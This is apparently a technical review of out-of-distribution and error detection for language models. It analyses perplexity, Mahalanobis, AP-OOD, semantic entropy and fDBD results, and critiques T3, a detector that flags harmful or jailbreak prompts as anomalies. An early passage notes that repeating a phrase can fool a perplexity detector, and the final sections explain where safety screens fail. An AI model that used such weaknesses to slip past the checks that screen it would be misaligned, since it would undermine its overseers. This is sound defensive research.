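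A high score on background shift is more useful when the classifier loses accuracy on the shifted inputs. The SST-2 classifier labelled 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, slightly more than its 93.8% on film reviews, so an operator who rejected the Yelp reviews would lose good answers. The SNLI classifier, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, lost 22.6 points of accuracy on RTE pairs, so a warning based on perplexity would be useful there.

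Perplexity is also a poor detector of repetitive outliers, because language models assign high probability to repetition, much as generative image models assign high density to single-colour images. When the outliers were ordinary sentence pairs with "and true is true" added five times, the AUROC of perplexity was 20%. Someone could therefore disguise an unfamiliar text by repeating a phrase.

### Why the MSP doesn't carry over to generated text

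A classifier chooses once from a fixed list and assigns a probability to every option. A language model that writes a 20-token summary makes 20 choices, each from a vocabulary of thousands. The probability of the whole summary shrinks as it gets longer, whatever the article is about, and there are too many possible summaries to find the most probable one by listing them. Several summaries may also be equally good. If a model divides its probability evenly between "The minister resigned" and "A minister has quit", the top probability for the first word is 0.5, even if the article is familiar.

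For language models, the nearest counterpart to maximum softmax probability is the perplexity of the output given the input. Perplexity largely corrects for the output's length, but not for probability being split among alternative wordings. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summariser, on BBC news articles and tested how well perplexity detected articles from other publishers. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the AUROC was 42%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the model tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar publishers. It often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

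Ren and colleagues built a detector that uses the model's internal vectors. The encoder, which reads the article, and the decoder, which writes the summary, each produce one vector per token. The researchers average each set to get one input vector and one output vector. There are no classes, so they fit a single Gaussian to the training vectors and measure the Mahalanobis distance to it. The relative Mahalanobis distance again subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, fitted here to a broad sample of web text called C4. A positive value means that the text is closer to the web sample than to the training data. For outputs, they fit the background Gaussian to vectors from the model's own summaries of web pages. An alternative is to train a simple classifier to separate the training vectors from the web vectors. Both methods require background text, much as outlier exposure does.

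| Score (AUROC, %) | CNN and *Daily Mail* | Newsroom (38 publishers) | Reddit stories | Samsum chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 42.4 | 66.5 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 65.1 | 79.9 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 82.8 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 95.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Trained classifier, input | 99.7 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

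### Deciding when to abstain

A publisher may still want summaries of CNN articles if they are good enough. Ren and colleagues therefore rank texts by perplexity and by relative Mahalanobis distance, convert each rank to a percentile, and add the two percentiles. The system withholds the outputs with the highest sums first. For example, a summary at the 60th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance gets 155, so the system would withhold it before one at the 90th and 20th, which gets 110.

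To test this, crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets. On BBC articles alone, the rank correlation with quality was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for the output distance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Across all four datasets, the correlations were 0.30 for perplexity, 0.39 for distance and 0.42 for their sum. Much of the distance score's correlation probably comes from separating the datasets, because the summariser does worse on chats and Reddit stories as a group. As the system withheld more outputs, it removed chats and Reddit stories first and kept nearly all the news articles until it had withheld about 30% of the total.

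For English–French translation, the relative Mahalanobis distance failed to detect legal texts, with an AUROC of 39% on the input vectors. These texts share many words with the training data, and the model translated them well, so missing them did little harm to a system meant to withhold bad translations.

### AP-OOD: what an average loses

Averaging the token vectors can erase the difference between a familiar text and an unfamiliar one. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, illustrate this with two-token texts in which each token is a vector of two numbers. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Each outlier has one token near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance measure applied to the averages can separate them.

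Their solution starts from another way to write the squared Mahalanobis distance. It is a sum over directions w_j of the squared difference between the text's average and the training average:

d² = Σ_j (w_j · z̄ − w_j · μ)²

AP-OOD replaces both averages with attention pooling, a weighted average in which tokens that point along w_j count for more. The weight of token t is

a_t = exp(β w_j · z_t) / Σ_s exp(β w_j · z_s)

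and the pooled value is Σ_t a_t (w_j · z_t). The training corpus gets a pooled value in the same way, from all its tokens together. When β is zero, every token has equal weight, and with as many directions as the vectors have dimensions, the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Along the direction w = (1, 1) with β = 1, the familiar tokens have values of 2 and −2 and weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled value is 1.93. The corpus consists of the same kinds of token, so it also pools to 1.93. Both tokens of an outlier have a value of 0, so the outlier pools to 0. The squared distance from the corpus is about 0 for a familiar text and 3.7 for an outlier.

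AP-OOD learns its directions from ID data by minimising

average of d² over training texts − Σ_j log ‖w_j‖²

The second term prevents a trivial solution in which every direction shrinks to zero, making all distances zero. The language model stays frozen. If some outliers are available, another version of the loss also increases their distances.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarisation test with PEGASUS. The table gives the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that keeps 95% of in-distribution texts, for methods that see no outliers in training. Perplexity is computed from the output, while the other methods use the input vectors. Deep SVDD trains a small network to map familiar inputs close to a single point.

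| Detector | CNN and *Daily Mail* | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Samsum chats | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 77.8% | 79.4% | 48.3% | 47.4% | 63.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.4% | 88.5% | 51.3% | 3.1% | 60.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 64.0% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 39.7% |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

Most of the improvement is on news from other publishers, where the average vectors are presumably most alike. AP-OOD has as many parameters here as the Mahalanobis method, so neither has an advantage in size. When Hofmann and colleagues supplied up to 10,000 web texts as training outliers, AP-OOD also beat the relative Mahalanobis distance and the trained classifier at every number of outliers tested.

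Detecting outliers was much harder in translation. Even AP-OOD's best average was 70.4% of outliers accepted, compared with 77.1% for perplexity. On passages from the Koran, AP-OOD accepted 80.5%, while a score based on the entropy of the model's predictions accepted 55.0%. Hofmann and colleagues think scores based on output probabilities are more competitive in translation because a source sentence leaves less freedom in wording than an article does.

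### What is in-distribution for a model trained on much of the web?

Each of these tests uses one dataset to define what is familiar, but a general-purpose language model has no such dataset. Its training data probably includes both *Daily Mail* articles and Reddit posts, along with most other texts a researcher might pick as outliers. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing large language models, argues that the usual notion of distribution shift fits them poorly because the boundaries of their tasks are unclear. Researchers could define in-distribution data by the fine-tuning data, the deployed task or the pretraining corpus.

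Fine-tuning data is the most natural choice for a likelihood ratio, which compares the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

S(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

A bank customer's message containing rare words might have a log-probability of −80 under a base model and −60 after the model is fine-tuned on banking questions, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of 20. A repetitive sentence might get −20 under both models, for a ratio of 0. The ratio therefore ranks the banking message as more familiar, even though the repetitive sentence has the higher likelihood. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) tests likelihoods and ratios with Llama and Mistral models on datasets that include CLINC150.

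Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object in *Trust The Typical* that the ratio requires running two models and assumes that the base model covers every anomaly. The definition also becomes vague when a model is fine-tuned in several stages on many tasks, as most chat assistants are.

The deployed task can define in-distribution (ID) data even without fine-tuning, as long as the operator has examples of it. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) defines ID data as the dataset of interest, not the pretraining data, and measures distances between the vectors of an unmodified RoBERTa. With newsgroup posts as the ID data and RTE sentence pairs as outliers, a detector using Mahalanobis distance accepted none of the outliers, compared with 24.8% after the best kind of fine-tuning.

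The advantage shifted to fine-tuning when the outliers were new categories from the same news source. The unmodified model accepted 93.9% of them, while a fine-tuned one accepted 46.7%. Uppaal and colleagues explain that pretraining groups texts by domain, while fine-tuning separates the classes within a domain. A bank could therefore use an unmodified model to detect cooking questions, but would probably need fine-tuning to detect questions about a banking service it doesn't offer.

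*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), a study of Llama models, finds that cosine distance, which is based on the angle between two vectors, can detect outliers with just one example per class. The Mahalanobis distance fails in that case because a single example can't show how a class varies. The paper attributes the success of cosine distance to isotropy, meaning that the vectors point in many directions rather than crowding into a narrow cone.

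The pretraining corpus seems the most faithful definition of familiar input, because it determines much of what a model could learn, but it is also the hardest to use. Hofmann and colleagues note that the data is often proprietary and so broad that outliers for a test are hard to find. They tested AP-OOD on Pythia-160M, a small language model, but left large ones to future work.

For an operator, the deployed task is the most practical of the three definitions, since anyone can collect examples of it and test against them. But a detector based on this definition can't replace failure detection, because a banking assistant built on a large model might correctly answer a cooking question, which is outside its task, and still give a wrong answer about a new banking rule.

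### Reused detectors and scattered tests

At least seven of the scores compared on image benchmarks reappear in these text studies: the MSP, energy, Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours, ViM and ReAct. The distance-based scores transfer most easily because they require only vectors. Ren and colleagues adapted three classifier scores to generators and found that these scores generally performed worse than their own methods. Ganguly and colleagues, who treat harmful prompts as outliers, report adapting ten detectors to text embeddings but list only nine, including ViM and ReAct. Both normally use a classifier's logits, which an embedding model doesn't produce, so the adapted versions must differ from the originals.

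No text benchmark plays the part that OpenOOD plays for images. CLINC150 comes closest, but researchers use it in incompatible ways:

- *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) uses the out-of-scope requests only for evaluation.
- *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 of them into the test set and runs experiments with 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents.
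- *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps 1,000 of them in its test and reports that two earlier papers on grouping texts had dropped them.
- *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) divides the data afresh into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 6:1:3.

Uppaal and colleagues instead use newsgroup posts as the familiar inputs and CLINC150 as the outliers, and get an AUROC of 100%. Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 to be difficult, but its short chatbot requests are easy to detect here because they look nothing like newsgroup posts.

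Using the same datasets doesn't guarantee comparable results. Hofmann and colleagues followed the translation test of Ren and colleagues, with the same training corpus and the same basic type of network. Ren and colleagues had reported an AUROC for perplexity of 34% on texts about information technology and 36% on film subtitles. Hofmann and colleagues report 91% on both. Ren and colleagues trained their translator for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000, which may account for some of the difference.

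## Using confidence to detect wrong answers from language models

A general-purpose language model has no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but failure detection doesn't require one. It requires only a way to grade the model's answers. Failure detection was the other task in the 2016 paper, where Hendrycks and Gimpel used the MSP to rank a classifier's correct predictions above its errors. Researchers on language models usually report AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. They often call the errors "hallucinations", though some papers apply the word to every wrong answer and others to only some of them.

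### The top probability in multiple-choice questions

A chat model comes closest to ordinary classification when it answers a multiple-choice question. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of these questions. They told each model to reply with only a letter, such as "B", and chose the most probable token at each step. They found the letter in the reply and recorded its softmax probability. This probability is the MSP, except that the softmax covers the model's whole vocabulary instead of just the listed options. The table gives results for six of the models.

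| Model | Answers correct | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | not available |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | not available |

More accurate models generally had higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models, although Mixtral shows that the relation is loose. The maximum logit did worse than the MSP on 10 of the 12 models where the two could be compared. This agrees with the results for image classifiers, where the maximum logit helped to find new classes but not errors.

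Confidence was less useful for detecting wrong answers on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. The average AUROC was only 58%, although the models were about as accurate as on the other sets. Plaut and colleagues suspect that the questions are designed to mislead. GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 78%.

### Calibration and ranking after chat training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is correct, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. A score can rank answers well without being calibrated, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found for the MSP in 2016.

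Most of the chat models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not clearly better calibrated. By contrast, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's large base models, trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose that option too rarely.

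Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version of their model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that people prefer. Its probabilities were far too extreme, but dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three sets of questions. With two options, this temperature turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%, and it can't change the AUROC because it keeps the probabilities in the same order. With more options, the order can change somewhat. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) lists similar fitted temperatures, 2.37 and 2.27, for two Llama models on difficult mathematics problems.

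Plaut and colleagues conclude that chat training distorts the information in a model's probabilities without erasing it. They tested only chat models, so this conclusion relies on a comparison with Anthropic's base models. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct test because it reports results for the same detectors on a three-billion-parameter Llama model before and after instruction training. On commonsense questions, the AUROC of their version of the MSP rose from 55.5% to 66.0%, and that of perplexity from 59.1% to 63.2%. The training did not appear to damage the ranking of answers by confidence, though this is one small model on one dataset, and its two versions made different errors.

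Poor calibration still makes it harder to decide when a model should answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two, and declining scores zero, then answering beats declining on average when p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3, where p is a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. This rule fails for an overconfident model, so Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose a cut-off for each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 60.0 to 65.2. Falcon 7B's rose from −112.9 to −2.7, still below the zero it would have scored by declining every question.

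### The probability of a whole answer

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this correction has had some success in experiments but has little theoretical justification.

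Averaging token probabilities can also hide one doubtful fact. Suppose a model gives a date a probability of 0.3. If the date is the whole answer and takes one token, the score is 0.3. If it appears in a 20-token sentence whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.93, even though the date's probability is still 0.3.

### The model's own estimate

Kadavath and colleagues instead had the model grade its own answers. They sampled an answer to a question, put both in a new prompt, and asked whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". Because the model chooses between two labels, however long the answer is, the probability is no longer divided among different wordings.

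Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 graded examples mainly improved calibration, not AUROC. Also including five answers sampled from the same model made the scores for short answers more accurate, but this helped less with code and long mathematical solutions. Models of every size judged the answers of smaller models more easily than those of larger ones.

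A second score, P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the language model and fine-tuned the whole network on these labels.

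| Test questions | AUROC after training on trivia | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 60.6% | 85.3% |
| Writing Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% |
| Mathematics word problems | 62.4% | 75.2% |

The four training tasks were the first four in the table, so the word problems were new to the detector in both cases. Training on more varied tasks improved the result, much as varied outliers had improved outlier exposure. But a detector that learns from examples may itself fail on questions unlike those in its training data. On new tasks, P(IK) was often poorly calibrated even when its AUROC was good.

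P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model, rather than whether a particular model can answer it. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained detectors for two models of similar ability but with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, which suggests that the score measures more than difficulty. A good estimate of difficulty would still help an operator withhold wrong answers.

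### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy addresses the problem of alternative wordings by comparing what several sampled answers mean. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect "confabulations", which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of a certain cancer drug sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on the random numbers used in sampling. The method has three steps:

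1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probability of each group c and compute the entropy, SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c).

A simpler version estimates P(c) as the share of sampled answers in group c, so it works even when the model's provider does not reveal token probabilities. For example, a model's ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" might have three different meanings.

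| Meaning | Answers | Share, p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning. Wording the six correct answers differently ("Canberra", "It's Canberra" and so on) doesn't change the score, but it would raise an entropy computed over exact wordings.

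The score of 0.90 applies to the question, so it is the same whether the system returns "Canberra" or "Sydney". If all ten answers were "Sydney", the entropy would be 0 and the error would go undetected. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

Their main experiment used six chat models and five datasets of trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and simple mathematics, with 400 test questions from each. The models answered in a single sentence, and GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0% over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 69.8% for P(True), 69.1% for ordinary entropy and 68.7% for a simplified form of P(IK). The simplified P(IK) did worse when its training questions came from a different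 dataset, while semantic entropy requires no training.

The grouping step can also cause errors. In one example, some answers gave a television service's launch date as 1998 and others as October 1, 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

Longer texts have to be split into claims first, because two accurate biographies of the same person can mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 21 short biographies and split them into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim would answer, then answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions. This score had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, when the most suspect 20% of claims were withheld, the remaining claims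 were slightly more accurate with P(True).

### Image detectors applied to reasoning

Liu and colleagues observe that a language model classifies at every step. Its last layer multiplies a feature vector z by one weight vector per token to produce logits, just as an image classifier does with one weight vector per class. Image detectors that use features and weights can therefore score each token. The researchers adapted NCI and fDBD, which two of them had developed for images.

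NCI measures how closely the features point towards the weight vector w of the most probable token:

s = w · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

Here μ is the average feature vector of the training data. fDBD measures how far the features would have to move for another token to become the most probable. For each alternative token, this distance is the gap between its logit and the predicted token's logit, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If the logits are 8 and 6 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 4, the distance is 0.5. fDBD averages these distances over the alternatives and divides by ‖z − μ‖. In both cases, a low score means an uncertain prediction.

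The detectors needed three changes to work with language models:

- The training data is usually secret or too large to average, so Liu and colleagues replaced μ with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. For the Llama model this point is zero, which makes NCI the maximum logit divided by the length of the feature vector. On commonsense questions this gave an AUROC of 66.1%, while an average computed from training questions gave 62.8%.
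- The vocabulary contains over 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant at any given step. Limiting fDBD to the 1,000 most probable alternatives raised its AUROC from 68.2% to 69.2%. LogitGap ignores the lowest logits for a similar reason.
- An answer contains many tokens, so they averaged the scores over all of them. This also worked when the model chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. The token actually chosen may then differ from the one that the detector scored.

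The detectors were tested on commonsense questions (CSQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and algebra questions (AQuA), with the models asked to write out their reasoning before answering. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for a Llama model with three billion parameters and a Qwen model with seven billion. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers and checks them for contradictions.

| Score | Llama, CSQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, CSQA | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA |
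|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| MSP | 66.0 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| P(True) | 47.7 | 51.0 | 39.4 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 64.2 | 74.3 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 70.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.6 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
| NCI | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| fDBD | 69.2 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

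fDBD did best in every column, by between 1.0 and 4.5 points over the strongest existing method. Some of that lead may be chance, especially on AQuA, which has only 254 questions. The advantage also depends on the length of the answers. Liu and colleagues report that it can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long.

The comparison disadvantages some competing methods more than others. Semantic entropy used three sampled answers here instead of ten. If it only counts answers, three samples allow only three possible scores (0, 0.64 and 1.10). Its grouping step also suits short answers better, because two correct solutions with different reasoning may not imply each other. More samples might not have helped much, since going from three to ten raised SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on AQuA only from 66.0% to 66.5%.

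The MSP's results on Qwen models seem to come from a numerical problem. Its AUROC was exactly 50.00% in five of the tests, which is what a detector gets when every answer has the same score. Rounding probabilities to 1 would have this effect. In earlier tests on image classifiers, the same rounding made the MSP look worse than it was.

Liu and colleagues count any incorrect response as a hallucination, so their task is failure detection in the terms used for image classifiers. School mathematics problems are a familiar kind of input, and every token in the answers belongs to the vocabulary. Their results show that two scores designed for OOD detection can also help find errors, but not that the errors occur because the questions are out-of-distribution.

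### How researchers grade the answers

An AUROC for error detection is only as reliable as the labels that mark answers right or wrong. Many studies produce these labels by counting the words that an answer shares with a reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "Paris is France's capital", only one word in four matches. The F1 score is 0.4, so the answer would count as wrong under a cut-off of 0.5. A detector that flags long answers would then get credit for catching an error, even though the answer is correct.

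*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this problem with ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap. When a language model graded the answers instead, measured performance fell by up to 45.9% for perplexity and up to 30.4% for a detector called Eigenscore. The paper also finds that simple measures of answer length match or beat semantic entropy and other sophisticated detectors. Farquhar and colleagues had avoided word overlap for sentence-length answers because of this problem with it, and checked GPT-4's grades against human ones.

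Grading only the final answer can also count faulty reasoning as correct. On the reasoning tests, Liu and colleagues extracted the last letter or number and ignored the steps before it. CSQA has five options, so a model that guesses will be right about a fifth of the time. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* raises a related objection to uncertainty scores in general, which is that a model can produce a confident, low-entropy explanation that is invalid.

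### Inheritance and parallel invention

Liu and colleagues build directly on image OOD detection, reusing two of its detectors and citing much of its literature. Plaut and colleagues also cite Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper and test both the MSP and the maximum logit. But they trace the idea of declining to answer when the top probability is low to a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore revived this use of the score more than they invented it.

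Other methods have a weaker connection to the 2016 paper. Kadavath and colleagues cite it among earlier work on calibration, but P(True) depends on a model's ability to answer questions about text, which the classifiers of 2016 lacked. Farquhar and colleagues do not cite it. They developed semantic entropy independently, building on older work on entropy and on methods for judging whether one sentence implies another. The use of AUROC in all of these papers is poor evidence of influence because the measure is standard in many fields.

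Research on OOD detection and research on detecting wrong answers from language models remain partly separate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), has separate chapters on hallucination, uncertainty and distribution shift, and covers OOD detection in the distribution shift chapter. A short section near the end discusses how these three topics relate to each other and to alignment.

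Which scores a product can use depends on its access to the model and the computing time available. A customer of an online model can compute the MSP or perplexity if the provider returns token probabilities, and can count meanings from the text of the answers alone. NCI and fDBD need the model's features and weights, so they suit providers and users of open models. In tests by Liu and colleagues, these two scores added about 2% to the time per token, whereas semantic entropy requires ten extra answers and a second model to compare them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in medical work, where a delay may matter less than a wrong answer, but does not report a hospital using it.

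## Anomaly detection as a safeguard for language models

Detecting wrong answers doesn't help when a language model answers a harmful request correctly. Developers commonly screen for such requests with classifiers trained on labelled examples of harm. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues argue that this leaves developers permanently behind, because new kinds of attack appear faster than anyone can label them. They propose modelling safe use instead and flagging whatever departs from it. Their detector, T3, needs no harmful prompts for training.

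The proposal assumes that harmful prompts are atypical. Ganguly and colleagues call adversarial prompts out-of-distribution "by definition", since they must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is doubtful for harmful requests in plain words, which can be quite ordinary text. A safe question about an obscure branch of botany may be far more unusual. In one of the paper's own comparisons, on a collection of harmful instructions called AdvBench, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 27%, so it usually ranked the harmful prompts as more familiar than the safe ones.

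### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 works in five steps:

1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts from public sets of instructions and conversations.
2. Turn each prompt into three vectors with three separate text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2), and scale every vector to length one.
3. For each encoder, compute four numbers that describe where a prompt lies relative to its neighbours.
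4. Fit a density model to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues try a mixture of Gaussians and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data.
5. Flag a new prompt if its 12 numbers would be unusual for a safe one.

Two of the four numbers compare the new prompt with the stored safe prompts alone. Each stored prompt has a neighbourhood just large enough to contain its k nearest stored prompts. "Precision" is 1 if the new prompt falls inside at least one of these neighbourhoods and 0 otherwise. "Density" is the number of neighbourhoods it falls inside, divided by k times the number of stored prompts.

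The other two numbers use a neighbourhood around the new prompt that is just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours among the other new prompts. "Recall" is the share of stored prompts inside that neighbourhood, and "coverage" is 1 if at least one stored prompt is inside it.

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, k is 1, and the stored prompts lie at 1, 2 and 3. A new prompt at 2.4 falls inside the neighbourhoods of 2 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 0.67. Its recall and coverage depend on the other new prompts in the batch. If the only other one is at 4, the neighbourhood of the prompt at 2.4 extends 1.6 in each direction and contains all three stored prompts, so recall and coverage are both 1. If the other one is at 2.5, the neighbourhood extends only 0.1 and contains no stored prompts, so recall and coverage are both 0. On these two measures, the same prompt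 can look normal in one batch and abnormal in another.

Most of T3's accuracy comes from these batch-dependent numbers. Its FPR95 on four test sets was between 21% and 35% with precision and density alone, but below 2% with all four numbers. A test set drawn from one harmful collection may contain many similar prompts, which shrinks their neighbourhoods and makes them easier to detect. This could explain why T3 reached an AUROC of 96% on AdvBench, where the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance. In use, a harmful prompt might arrive alone among ordinary ones.

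Batch size matters too. Ganguly and colleagues prove that a safe prompt's expected recall is k/n, where n is the number of new prompts. When fitting the density model, they split the safe prompts in half and compare the halves, so n is about 20,000. With k = 5, expected recall is 0.025% during fitting but 16% in a batch of 32. Unless the software compensates, a density model fitted to recall near 0.025% could treat 16% as abnormal.

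### What the headline figures measure

On OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts, T3 with the one-class SVM had an FPR95 of 2.0%. Ganguly and colleagues compare this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a classifier they call the best baseline, but they also report lower rates for PolyGuard, another classifier (53.2%), and Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity (51.7%). On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, Perspective API did better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

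Some of the worst baseline figures are artefacts of how outputs were scored. Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers, normally outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", with a category of harm. Ganguly and colleagues turned these labels into a few fixed scores, which left almost no choice of threshold, and FPR95 was 100% on every toxicity test. When they used the probability of the word "safe" instead, one version's FPR95 on OffensEval fell to 70%.

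It is also unclear which error FPR95 counts here. The paper defines it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but its figures better fit the share of harmful prompts missed when 5% of safe ones are flagged. In one test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, T3's FPR95 was 4.35%, which matches two out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. If the OffensEval figure is also a miss rate, T3 missed 2.0% of the offensive posts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of safe prompts, which is still a good result on that test. But if one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, about 98% of the alarms at that threshold would be false.

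AUROC avoids this ambiguity. The table gives AUROC scores for the one-class SVM version of T3 and three detectors of known harms, first on two toxicity sets, then on five sets of harmful requests.

| Harmful test set | T3 | Perspective API | OpenAI moderation service | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 99.4% | 92.1% | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Civil Comments | 96.8% | 97.1% | 89.2% | 87.9% |
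| AdvBench | 95.8% | 79.0% | 89.1% | 82.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 72.3% | 83.7% | 68.2% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 75.9% | 68.3% | 88.3% | 77.5% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 79.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 79.3% | 82.6% | 84.2% |

The Gaussian mixture version did better on the last three sets, at 83%, 73% and 68%, but still worse than the best classifier on each.

### Harm or source?

In the toxicity tests, the safe examples are mostly instructions to an assistant, while many of the harmful ones are posts and comments written for other people. A detector could get a high AUROC by separating instructions from social-media posts, whether or not the posts are offensive. Image benchmarks had the same weakness when outliers differed from the training data in style as well as content. The table is consistent with this explanation, since T3 does best on posts and comments and much worse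 on several sets of requests to an assistant, which resemble the safe prompts in form.

A direct control would be to score harmless posts from the same collections. If T3 flagged them as often as the offensive ones, it would be detecting the posts' source, not their offensiveness. WildGuardMix, another test set in the paper, could have supplied such a control because it labels prompts as harmful or harmless. But Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of that test from their usual mixture, and they counted every prompt marked "adversarial" as harmful, whatever its harm label.

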